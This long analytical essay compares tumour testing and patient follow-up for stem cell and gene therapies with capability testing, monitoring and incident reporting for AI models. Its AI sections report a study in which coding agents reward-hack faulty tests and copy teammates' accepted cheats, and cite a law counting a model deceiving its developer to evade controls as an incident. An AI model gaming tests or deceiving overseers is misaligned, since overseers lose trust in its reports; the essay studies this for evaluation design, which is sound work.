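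To identify the cells, the researchers enclosed the earlier product in a gel that kept mouse cells out, and retrieved it after two and six months. They measured which genes were active in each cell and compared the results with those from cells before implantation and from natural human islets. One group of cells appeared only after implantation. It resembled immature connective tissue and smooth muscle, and some of its active genes were typical of the uterus. The researchers found the matching proteins in the growths.

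None of the genes specific to this group was active before implantation, so a laboratory could not have used them to screen the product. The cells probably descended from the few remaining immature cells, which had not yet committed to this type. Another laboratory's grafts contained a similar group, although that laboratory had used different stem cells and methods. The cysts in earlier products may have kept researchers from noticing these growths sooner.

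Testing each possible remedy would have taken six months, so Hiyoshi and colleagues looked for a way to make the cells appear in a dish. Four weeks in a plain medium did not produce them. When the team added epidermal growth factor, a protein that stimulates cell division, a group of cells appeared with nearly the same pattern of gene activity as the original cells, which let the researchers compare drugs in weeks.

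Because the unwanted cells resembled uterine tissue, the team tried drugs for cancer of the uterine lining. Docetaxel, which kills dividing cells, worked best and did not reduce the number of hormone-producing cells. The team added it to the manufacturing process and implanted more than 300 million treated cells in 85 mice. They found no unwanted growths or cysts, and the cells still returned diabetic mice's blood sugar to normal.

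By the rule of three, that result puts the upper bound at about one growth per 100 million cells. This is a clear improvement, but the data are still consistent with ten growths in a patient who needs a billion cells. The drug may also miss an unwanted cell that divides slowly.

### Tools, memory and training as the site

The closest equivalent of the transplant site for an AI model is its *harness* or *scaffold*, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and controls when the model acts. This comparison is an inference, but researchers have measured how much the harness matters. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of three scaffolds in which the choice of scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 percentage points. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises AISI's finding that better access to tools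 consistently improved performance on hacking tests.

*HarnessX* (2026) kept several models unchanged while an AI agent repeatedly rewrote the harness, the software around each model. Scores rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, by an average of 14.5 percentage points. On a set of 55 software repairs, GPT-5.4 went from 25 successes to 35. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 53% to 97% on a test of simulated household tasks.

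Some of these gains may not carry over to other tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that developers sometimes improve a harness on the same kind of test they later use to measure it. The paper separates gains into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder that may generalise. A safety evaluator should discount the overfitting but still count the gain from extra computation, because an attacker can buy more computation too.

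Memory can also help. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes a harness that learns from records of earlier runs. It solved 80.6% of a set of command-line tasks, 8.4 percentage points more than the best of four other harnesses, though the comparison did not always separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. When AISI gave models larger token budgets for hacking, it also gave them a tool that condensed their earlier work to help them keep track of it. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from this setup rather than from the models.

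More scaffolding does not always help. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that scaffolding raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 48.8% to 75.0%, but Gemini-3.5-flash's only from 76.1% to 87.1%. The extra rules sometimes made the stronger model worse at tasks it already handled well. The paper attributes most of the gains to abilities that the models already had but used unreliably. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) similarly found that added planning steps and coordination between several workers often helped strong agents little or made them worse.

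An evaluator therefore can't assume that the most elaborate harness gives a model the best chance to succeed. It would be safer to try a plain setup as well and keep the better result for each task. *Mingbird* cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models changed with the harness, so a developer who plans to clear a new model because it scored below an older one should first check that this holds in more than one setup.

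Unlike a new harness, further training changes the model itself. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* suggests that training on agent tasks can teach a model to plan and recover from errors without the software that used to handle both. *CoTrace* (2026) alternates between improving the harness and training the model, so each search for a better harness starts from the remaining failures. An evaluator who tests new tools and new training separately could miss capabilities that result from combining them.

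### Which deployment to test

A surgeon puts the cells only in the chosen site, but an AI developer may release one model to thousands of customers, who connect it to different tools and data. No single test environment can be realistic for all those customers.

The retinal programme suggests using two kinds of test. The first would look for the ability under the most favourable conditions, with strong tools, ample memory and further training where users could do it. The second would place the model in a few typical deployments, with their actual permissions and safeguards, to see what harm could follow. If the first test found the ability and the second found no harm, the first result would still matter, because a user could move the model to a less restricted setting.

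The safeguards in a deployment may also work against only some hazards, as PEDF does. A filter that blocks requests about pathogens won't stop an agent that has permission to delete a company's files. A developer who accepts a more capable model because of a safeguard should test that safeguard against each kind of harm separately, and test again when a customer removes or replaces it.

Some companies already try to anticipate what others will add to their models. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework in which the company commits to testing models with the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use. They still gave the framework only 25% for how it accounts for improvements after training, partly because it contains little about how these improvements differ between types of model.

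Hiyoshi and colleagues' culture test also suggests how a developer could respond if a dangerous ability appears after release. The developer could look for a short test that brings out the same ability under controlled conditions. The developer would first have to check that the test reproduces the original problem, as the researchers did with gene activity. It could then use the test to compare remedies quickly and to check later models.

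### When other agents are part of the site

Other AI agents can change a model's behaviour without changing the model or its tools. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were not to work around the tests and to report any problem they could not solve. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

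Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

A single example was often enough to lead an agent to cheat. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated.

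Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest work. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

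The network comparison and the 94% figure are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments in which Vaid planted a record and changed one feature at a time. The teams behind the 94% figure saw whatever their teammates had submitted. Most agents in the networks got cheating neighbours by chance as the rounds went on, and some agents cheated after seeing honest solutions fail. The task also mattered, because all 3,055 agents followed the rule in networks that worked on a second problem.

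Real deployments may be less clear-cut. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes behaviour that seemed to spread through a group of agents, but notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### How far copied cheating resembles growth

The spread of cheating from one agent to its neighbours is a little like a tumour growing from a single cell. In both cases, a hazard that is rare at the start can become common, so an average from the first day is a poor guide to the later risk. A larger group is also more likely to include an agent that cheats first. When Vaid put agents in teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 cheated. At that rate, if agents acted independently, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 256 would cheat and give the others an example to copy.

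But the study measured a tendency to cheat, not a new capability. Some agents cheated without seeing an example, so they already knew how. Seeing a working method may have helped, since an anonymous example raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Permission seems to have mattered more. Without any example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

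The hazard also spreads differently. A tumour cell divides, and its descendants inherit whatever made it dangerous. In Vaid's experiments, the number of agents stayed the same and their weights did not change. The agents copied what they read, which is more like cells responding to signals from their neighbours. Signals can also suppress a hazard. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 61 of 80 agents to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

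The habit mostly disappeared when the agent's context was cleared. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An operator could therefore stop much of the spread by clearing the shared record and starting new agents, whereas removing the cell that started a tumour does not remove the tumour.

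Vaid recommends testing agents in groups where they can see one another's graded work. As a spiked control, an evaluator could plant cheating submissions marked as accepted in the record, increasing their number until half of the agents cheat. One such submission would be more than enough for GPT-4.1. The evaluator should also test any memory that carries over between tasks, because it could keep the cheating going after the original agents are gone.

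Training a model on the agents' accepted work would be more like cell growth. If a cheat in the training data changed the model's weights, every new copy could inherit the tendency to cheat. Vaid did not test this and leaves the question open.

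## How long to watch, before and after release

Tumours take time to grow, so even a sensitive test can miss a dangerous product if it ends too early. Cell therapy developers have to decide how long to monitor their test animals and, later, their patients. Most monitoring of an AI model happens after release.

### When to end an animal study

A cubic centimetre of tumour contains very roughly a billion cells, which one cell can produce through 30 doublings. That takes five months if the cells double every five days, but if they double every 60 days it takes five years, which is longer than a mouse lives.

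A laboratory can't know the growth rate of a hazard it hasn't found, so it uses its control cells to set the length of the study. MHLW advises giving groups of mice different numbers of these cells and recording when tumours appear at TPDmin, the smallest dose that produces any. The share of mice with tumours at that dose rises and then levels off, and the laboratory should watch the mice that received the product until well after that point. The smallest dose is the right one to time because its tumours take the longest to appear. A tumour that starts from 100 cells needs almost seven more doublings to reach the same size as one that starts from 10,000.

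For iPS cells and HeLa cells under the skin of NOG mice, the tumour rate levels off within four to six months. Each laboratory has to confirm this for itself, because the technician's skill and the way the cells were grown can change the timing. If a laboratory has no control group to guide it, MHLW recommends watching the animals until they die, natural disease starts to interfere, or the laboratory can no longer find the transplanted cells. Some developers continue for 52 weeks, and a few studies have run for 84 weeks.

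One problem with long studies is that old mice get cancer anyway, though in NOG mice this is rare before 48 weeks. MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026), the official review of the Parkinson's treatment Amchepry, describes mouse studies of 26, 39 and 52 weeks. Some mice in the 52-week study had tumours, but these tested negative for a marker of human cells, so the manufacturer, Sumitomo Pharma, concluded that they came from the mice's own cells.

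A longer study can also clear a product of suspicion. In the 26-week study, mice that received Amchepry cells in Matrigel under the skin developed lumps. The lumps tended to shrink, and Sumitomo attributed them to the gel and the inflammation around it. A shorter study might have left the company with lumps it couldn't explain.

But extra time doesn't help if the hazard can't grow in the test. Sumitomo also injected mice under the skin with 600,000 of the iPS cells it uses to make Amchepry, and no tumours grew in 26 weeks. A different iPS line did form tumours there within 16 weeks, so the method worked in general. But Sumitomo's line formed teratomas in the brain and the testes, not under the skin. The lack of tumours under the skin is therefore almost no evidence about leftover stem cells in this product.

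Better evidence comes from a study in which Sumitomo transplanted 200,000 Amchepry cells into the brains of mice, along with as many iPS cells as the product's specification would allow in that number. None of these mice had a tumour from the transplant after 39 weeks. The company calculates that the dose was 40 times the patient's by body weight, or 7.3 times by the volume of the striatum, the brain region that receives the cells. But each mouse received only 1/27 as many cells as go into one side of a patient's brain, and only 1/27 as many iPS cells as the specification would allow there.

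Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Preclinical Safety Evaluation of Clinical‐Grade hESC‐Derived Multipotent Mesenchymal Stem Cells*, also watched their animals for 52 weeks and found no tumours from their product, a treatment for a painful bladder disease. However, they used nude mice, which MHLW considers too insensitive for this purpose. When they deliberately added embryonic stem cells to the product, teratomas grew only when these cells made up more than 1% of the 2 million injected, so a mouse could receive 20,000 of them and stay free of teratomas for the whole year.

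### Growths in patients

Doctors have published only a handful of cases in which transplanted cells formed a growth in a patient. The delay between transplant and growth ranged from two months to eight years.

*Distinctive Clinical and Pathologic Features of Immature Teratomas* (Han, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the fastest case, in a man with diabetes who had received injections of insulin-producing cells in his shoulder muscle at another hospital. The cells were derived from his own iPS cells, so his immune system was unlikely to attack them. Two months later he had a mass at the injection site and swollen lymph nodes in his armpit. The mass was an immature teratoma, which grew quickly, spread to the lymph nodes and did not respond to the usual chemotherapy.

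The tumour cells contained OCT4 and SOX2, two proteins typical of pluripotent cells, but no insulin. This suggests that the tumour grew from residual undifferentiated cells, the impurity that laboratories can measure most reliably. A good PCR or culture test might well have kept this product from being used. It is unclear whether the man was in a trial. A blog post, *Weekly reads* (2022), calls his treatment a diabetes trial, while Han and colleagues describe a treatment at another hospital and call for standardised trials.

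The slower cases did not involve iPS cells. *Donor-Derived Brain Tumor Following Neural Stem Cell Transplantation* (Amariglio, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2009) describes a boy with ataxia telangiectasia, an inherited disease that damages the brain and weakens the immune system. Doctors in Moscow injected neural stem cells from aborted fetuses into his brain and spinal fluid in May 2001, March 2002 and July 2004. In February 2005 he had headaches, and a scan showed growths beside his brain stem and at the base of his spine.

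Genetic tests proved that the tumour had grown from the transplant. The tumour cells lacked a mutation that the boy had inherited from both parents. The tumour contained both male and female cells, and tissue typing showed that they came from at least two donors.

Papers usually give the delay as four years, counting from the first treatment. It was seven months from the last one, and nobody can tell which injection caused the growth beside the brain stem. After the diagnosis, the growth took up to three years to double in volume. At that pace it could not have developed from a single cell in four years, so it must have started from many cells or grown much faster at first.

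The longest delay, eight years, followed a transplant of nasal tissue. *Autograft-derived spinal cord mass following olfactory mucosal cell transplantation* (Dlouhy et al., 2014) describes a woman whose surgeons had placed tissue from the lining of her own nose in her injured spinal cord. Other surgeons later removed a mass that contained nasal tissue and mucus. MHLW calls this a mass rather than a tumour because "mass" can mean any lump. The ministry also notes that the first surgeons had not processed the cells, so there was no manufactured product to test.

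MHLW lists another case from what doctors call stem cell tourism. A clinic injected a stroke patient with mesenchymal, embryonic and fetal neural stem cells, and a tumour grew in the patient's spinal cord.

The Moscow and stroke patients seem to have been treated outside regulated trials, and the nasal operation was experimental surgery. These cases show that transplants can cause growths, sometimes years later. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people such clinics have treated.

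### No tumours in 1,200 trial patients

Regulated trials have a much better record. In *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived therapies in clinical trial*, Kirkeby, Main and Carpenter (2025) counted 116 approved trials of 83 products by December 2024, in which more than 1,200 patients had received over 100 billion cells. They contacted every trial's sponsor and left out trials they could not verify. According to *Clinical trials using human pluripotent stem cells worldwide* (2025), an announcement from Kirkeby's research centre, reNEW, nobody had reported a tumour in any of the trials.

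By the rule of three, if none of 1,200 patients developed a tumour, the 95% upper bound on the tumour rate is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. If the diabetes patient belongs in the count, that one tumour raises the bound to about 0.4%. Either figure would reassure people with a serious disease if it applied to them.

The bound's main weakness is that it ignores how long each patient was followed. A patient treated six months before the count contributes as much to the 1,200 as one treated ten years before, but the more recent patient's result provides no evidence about a tumour that takes four years to appear. If doctors had followed only 300 of the patients for four years, the bound for slow tumours would be 1%.

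Longer records exist, but for very few people. Between 2020 and 2025, a team at Keio University (2026) treated four patients with recent spinal cord injuries. Each received about 2 million cells grown from iPS cells, according to *Long-Term Safety of iPS Spinal Cord Therapy Confirmed in Japan*. The team found no tumours up to four years after the transplants, but with only four patients, the upper bound on the tumour rate is 53%.

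The other weakness is that the 1,200 patients received very different products. According to *Elimination of tumorigenic pluripotent stem cells from their differentiated cell therapy products*, about 22% of trials used retinal cells, 18% natural killer cells (immune cells that attack tumours), 14% neural cells and 12% heart muscle cells. Natural killer cells usually survive for only weeks, so they have little time to form a tumour. Retinal pigment cells release a protein that kills stem cells. The absence of tumours with either type is therefore weak evidence about whether cells meant to stay in the brain for life will form them.

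If the patients were spread across cell types in the same proportions as the trials, about 170 of them received neural cells, and the bound for that group would be 1.8%. The average product had only 14 or 15 patients, which gives a bound of about 19%. The pooled figure of 0.25% would apply to a new product only if it were as safe as the average of the others, which a product made from a contaminated cell bank would not be.

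### Japan's conditional approvals

Japan can approve a cell therapy for a limited time based on a small trial, and require the company to collect the missing evidence from paying patients. In March 2026 it approved two iPS products this way, Amchepry (Sumitomo Pharma, *Announcement on the Approval for Manufacturing and Marketing Authorization*, 2026) and RiHeart, a heart muscle sheet.

| | Patients in the trial | Upper bound on tumour rate | Patients planned after approval | Upper bound if none develops a tumour |
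|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amchepry | 7 | 35% | 90–130 | 2.3–3.3% |
| RiHeart | 8 | 31% | 75 | 3.9% |

The bounds in the table assume no tumours. MHLW reports none in the seven Amchepry patients. By October 2025, doctors had followed most of them for between three and more than seven years. One patient died of aspiration pneumonia a little over four years after the transplant. The company behind RiHeart has until 2033 to prove that the treatment works, according to Japan Today, so its deadline is more about showing benefit than detecting rare harm.

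Amchepry's approval lasts seven years, and Sumitomo must collect data on every patient treated. In a new clinical study, 30 patients aged 65 or younger and five older patients will be assessed regularly for 96 weeks. Shimomura (2026) reports in *Sumitomo to Launch Post-Marketing Study for iPSC Therapy by Year-End* that the company planned to start the study before the end of 2026. The first patient to receive the approved product had her transplant in early October, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*.

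A separate survey covers all the patients, including those who have finished the study. In the first year after a transplant, doctors record every adverse event. After that, they record serious events and a few other items. One of these is tumours, a category that includes nerve damage from an overgrown graft. The survey continues until the regulator decides whether to grant full approval.

This design is thorough, but it includes few patients. If Amchepry caused tumours in 1% of patients, a survey of 130 people would have a 27% chance of finding none, even if every tumour appeared before the survey ended. Patients who receive the transplant late in the seven years may also have only a short follow-up when the regulator makes its decision.

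### Using early growth to predict later harm

The Amchepry trial's one way of accounting for growth after its two-year observation period was a safety limit on graft size. Doctors measured each graft with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the limit was 3 cubic centimetres at 24 months. It came from Japanese stroke guidelines, under which surgeons consider operating on a bleed in the same part of the brain when it reaches 31 cubic centimetres. A graft that grew steadily to 3.1 cubic centimetres in two years would reach 31 in 20 years.

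The largest graft at 24 months was 0.43 cubic centimetres, about a seventh of the limit. On average, the grafts grew 2.3-fold between the first month and the first year, but only 1.2-fold in the second year. Sumitomo attributes the growth to maturing nerve cells that spread out and extend new fibres, and expects it to slow further.

The calculation assumes that a graft grows by the same amount every year, but a tumour tends to grow faster as it gets larger. A graft of 3 cubic centimetres that doubled every year would reach 31 cubic centimetres in less than three and a half years. The measurements were also noisy. One patient's left graft measured 0.28 cubic centimetres at 16 months, 0.10 at 18 months and 0.43 at 24 months. That much variation could hide a real change in growth, so the doctors need to keep scanning. They also used a tracer that builds up in dividing cells, and saw nothing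 abnormal in any patient at six months.

AI developers could use the same reasoning, although this is an inference. Before release, a developer could choose a measurable early sign of a dangerous ability, such as completing the first few steps of a long cyberattack, and set a limit well below the level that would cause serious harm. The developer would have to allow for sudden improvement, just as a doctor does for a graft that starts to double.

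### Fifteen years of follow-up

The longest routine follow-up is for gene therapies that insert new DNA into a patient's chromosomes. The DNA can land next to a gene that controls cell division and switch it on, and the cell may take years to become cancerous. In *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020), the FDA recommends observing patients for up to 15 years after they receive these products. Doctors examine the patients at least once a year for the first five years, then contact them every year for another ten.

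Skysona shows why such a long period can matter. It treats boys with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain's white matter. Doctors remove a boy's blood stem cells, use a virus to insert a working gene, and return the cells. When the FDA approved Skysona in 2022, three of the 67 boys in the trials had developed a blood cancer. By 2024 seven had, and in August 2025 the FDA put the number at ten, or 15%.

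Three estimates of the risk in the same 67 boys therefore ranged from 4% to 15%, depending on when someone counted the cases. *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* (Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues, 2024) describes the first seven cases, which doctors diagnosed 14 to 92 months after treatment. Only one was diagnosed within the first two years, so a two-year study of the same boys would have put the rate at 1 in 67.

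CAR-T treatment carries a much smaller risk. Doctors take a cancer patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and insert a gene that helps the cells attack the cancer. By the end of 2023, the FDA had received reports of 22 new T-cell cancers after more than 27,000 doses in the United States. *Secondary Cancers after Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* (Verdun and Marks, 2024) reports that three of these cancers contained the inserted gene, so the treatment probably contributed to them. The true number of cancers may be higher because doctors don't report every case.

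Twenty-two in 27,000 is about one in 1,200, and the pluripotent stem cell trials have had about 1,200 patients. If the stem cell treatments caused tumours at the same rate, there would be a 38% chance of seeing none in the trials so far. The FDA noticed the T-cell cancers only after doctors had treated tens of thousands of patients.

Follow-up periods also depend on what researchers expect. Many gene therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), which mostly leaves the patient's chromosomes alone, so the FDA generally recommends only up to five years of observation. In May 2026, Medical Brief's *Boy’s brain tumour linked to gene treatment* reported on a child who had received an AAV therapy at 13 months and developed a brain tumour years later, which surgeons removed safely. Part of the virus's cargo had inserted into his DNA. The tumour appears to be the first cancer that researchers have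 linked to a gene therapy given directly into the body, although thousands of people have received AAV.

A late tumour may also appear after the trial team has dissolved and the contract for running the trial has ended, as Alsumidaie (2026) describes in *The Cancer Nobody Saw Coming*. Someone therefore has to store the records and samples, and pay for the storage, for as long as the hazard can last.

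### Watching an AI model in use

When people use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record their requests and the model's answers. Automated classifiers search for signs of misuse, and investigators review the accounts they flag. The developer can also use these records to find failures that were too rare to show up in pre-release tests. No cell therapy company has such a detailed record of how people use its product.

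Finding misuse among so many requests is the hard part. Suppose one request in a million is serious misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a billion requests, it would catch 900 cases of misuse and raise about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be actual misuse. A developer therefore needs further checks to narrow down the flags, and patterns across a whole account may be more useful than single requests. Some customers' agreements also limit what the developer may store.

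Monitoring has nevertheless exposed serious misuse. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts and notifying the victims. A few of the attacks succeeded, and the attackers had begun to do harm before monitoring detected them.

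Developers can also repeat their tests after release. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to repeat them after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The EU's code of practice asks companies to update safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A fixed interval is easy to check, but it isn't clearly related to how long dangerous abilities stay hidden.

MHLW's rule for mouse studies suggests a better basis for deciding how long to keep retesting a model, though nobody seems to have adopted it for AI. An evaluator could take models released two or three years ago, test them with each later generation of tools and prompts, and plot how their scores rose with time since release. If the scores levelled off after 18 months, retests of current models should continue well past that point. The old models would serve the same purpose as the control cells at TPDmin,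 but they might be a poor guide because newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones did.

To run such tests, developers would need to keep the weights of retired models and enough information to recreate their original setup. If an investigator traces an attack to a model that the developer has deleted, nobody can check what the model was able to do, which is the AI version of the problem that Alsumidaie raises.

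### How quickly developers must report harm

Drug regulators and the new AI laws set deadlines that look similar, but different events start the clock.

| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug and cell therapy trials | Unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the product may have caused | 7 days |
| FDA, drug and cell therapy trials | Other serious, unexpected reactions that the product may have caused; animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people | 15 days |
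| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

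New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than either FDA deadline, but a company running a drug trial has to report much smaller events, such as one unexpected tumour in one patient if the product may have caused it. In California, a critical safety incident is closer to a disaster, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, if it happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

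The FDA's rule on animal and laboratory findings has no clear counterpart in California's incident reporting rules. Suppose a company discovers a month after release that its model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If nobody has used this ability yet, the discovery may not count as a critical safety incident. A cell therapy company that saw unexpected tumours in its mice would probably have 15 days to report them, even if every patient was healthy.

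Adding such findings to the AI rules would make the reports much more useful for finding a hazard before it harms many people, which is the purpose of follow-up. It would also create a risk that cell companies don't face when they report tumours in mice, because a report that describes how to bring out a dangerous ability could help an attacker. Developers would therefore need to send such reports to the regulator in confidence.

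### Where patient follow-up does not fit

A graft may stay in a patient for life, but a developer may replace a model within months, so following one model for 15 years would make little sense. The next model usually has the same abilities and more, so a late discovery about an old model is also a warning about its successors. It may be more useful to follow a family of models and test each new member for every dangerous ability found in an earlier one.

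Patients in a trial agree to follow-up, but an AI developer rarely learns what users did with its model's answers. Sumitomo's survey will include every Amchepry patient, so the company can calculate what proportion develop tumours. An AI developer knows how many requests its model has answered, but has no comparable way to count the people the model helped to cause harm.

The harm may also affect someone who has never used the model. The organisations targeted in the espionage case were not the customers whose requests Anthropic was monitoring, and a victim usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. Doctors could trace the tumour in the boy with ataxia telangiectasia to the transplant because the tumour cells lacked his mutation, but malicious code generally contains no comparable evidence of its origin. Without the developer's records, an investigator might never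 connect an attack with a model.

For the most dangerous abilities, a developer could get closer to patient follow-up by first releasing them only to organisations whose identity it has checked, and requiring those organisations to report problems. It would then have a known number of users, much like the patients in Japan's surveys. This is an inference from the medical practice. But careful, vetted organisations would be the least likely to misuse the model, so a trial period with no reported problems would be better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

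### Once the weights are public

None of this monitoring works when people run a model on their own computers, because the developer can't see their requests or ban them. A cell company that discovered a contaminated batch could stop using it and contact the patients, and surgeons could remove some of the tumours. An AI developer can still test its own copy of the model and warn people about what it finds, but it can't recall other people's copies.

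Open models also limit how long monitoring of closed models can protect the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

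Suppose a developer releases a closed model and discovers four months later that it has a dangerous hacking ability. If an open model catches up six months after the release, defenders have two months to prepare. If it catches up after three months, anyone can download a model with that ability a month before the first developer knows the ability exists. These gaps are estimated averages over many tasks, so a particular ability could reach open models sooner or later.

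Closed models can therefore provide early warning about open ones, but only if the developers of closed models look for dangerous abilities in the first weeks after release and share what they find. Retesting every six months would be too slow, because open models trail closed ones in hacking by only about that long. Before publishing the weights, the developer of an open model could test for every ability that others have reported.

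## When to stop, and what allows a restart

Monitoring patients or users helps only if someone can act on the findings. The FDA can delay or suspend a trial by issuing a *clinical hold*. No US agency seems to have a comparable power over AI models.

### How a clinical hold works

US law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug or cell product across state lines. To run a trial, the company in charge (the sponsor) asks the FDA for an exemption. Under the FDA's procedure for biological products, *SOPP 8201* (2026), the exemption takes effect 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency imposes a hold, so a new trial can start without the FDA's explicit approval.

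The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lists the legal grounds for stopping a trial. The FDA can put an early trial on hold if participants "are or would be" exposed to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure that describes the product to them is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. It can put a later trial on hold on any of these grounds, or if the design clearly can't meet the trial's aims.

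When a hazard is hidden, insufficient information may be the most important ground for a clinical hold, because the FDA doesn't have to show that the product is dangerous. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists example reasons for a hold, including an impurity profile that suggests a hazard and one too poorly defined to assess. A developer whose test could miss 20,000 stem cells in a dose might face a hold for the second reason.

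Reviewers raise the concern, their branch chief has to agree with it, and the director of the clinical division makes the final decision. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to settle the matter with the sponsor. In its guidance on holds, the agency reports that most potential holds end at this stage, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients.

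A full hold stops every study under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one study or part of its protocol. During a hold on an ongoing study, the sponsor can't enrol anyone new, and patients should come off the treatment unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Patients can't come off a transplant they have already had, so a hold on a cell therapy mainly protects people who haven't been treated yet.

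The FDA has 30 days to explain the hold in writing and list the steps that would resolve it. The agency has another 30 days to decide whether to lift the hold, starting only when the sponsor has answered every point. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold until the agency notifies the sponsor that it can resume.

A sponsor that disagrees can appeal. If all its studies remain on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive. The agency can also terminate it, after which the sponsor has to end the trials and recall or dispose of any unused product.

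Clinical holds are common. Holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, according to the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022, 121 of them partial. The public often hears about a hold only from the company. An FDA spokesperson, asked about the case below for *Cysts stall stem cell trial?*, told The Scientist that the agency does not confirm or comment on holds.

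### Cysts in Geron's rats

In January 2009 the FDA cleared the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells. Geron, a California company, planned to treat patients with recent spinal cord injuries by injecting GRNOPC1, immature cells that can develop into the cells that insulate nerve fibres. In August, before Geron had treated anyone, the FDA put the trial on hold.

The reason for the hold was cysts in animals. Geron said in a statement that a few animals in earlier studies had developed microscopic cysts at the injury site, although the cells had passed the company's release tests, and that a new study had found cysts more often. These cysts were not growing, stayed within the injury and did the animals no apparent harm, and no animal had a teratoma. Geron also said that up to half of people with spinal cord injuries develop much larger cysts anyway.

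If that account is right, the cysts were probably harmless. But the release tests had not predicted the cysts, so those tests might have missed something worse. Geron looked for cell features linked to cysts in all its studies and found several candidate markers. It then used the markers to check a batch of cells, and that batch caused no cysts in injured rats. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one batch and Geron did not say how many rats it used.

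The FDA lifted the hold on July 30, 2010, after about 11 months. *Updates to Stem Cell Research Oversight* (Garcia, 2010), a presentation to Stanford's review panel, notes that Geron had developed new markers and tests to ensure safety. The FDA's reasoning is not public, but the restart seems to have depended on a test that could predict the cysts rather than on proof that they were harmless. The first patient received the cells that October, in a trial of up to ten people, according to Geron's *Form 10-K* for 2010. Geron ended its stem cell work in November 2011 to save money.

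### Mutations that nobody could interpret

Geron could see and count the cysts, but the Japanese team behind the first iPS cell treatment had to judge a warning sign that had no visible effect.

The team's first patient received a retinal sheet on September 12, 2014. A year later, RIKEN's *First patient in iPS study doing well after one year* (2015) reported that the graft was alive, with no sign of a tumour. Her vision had stopped getting worse, but the lead surgeon, Yasuo Kurimoto, cautioned that this might be because he had removed abnormal blood vessels during the operation.

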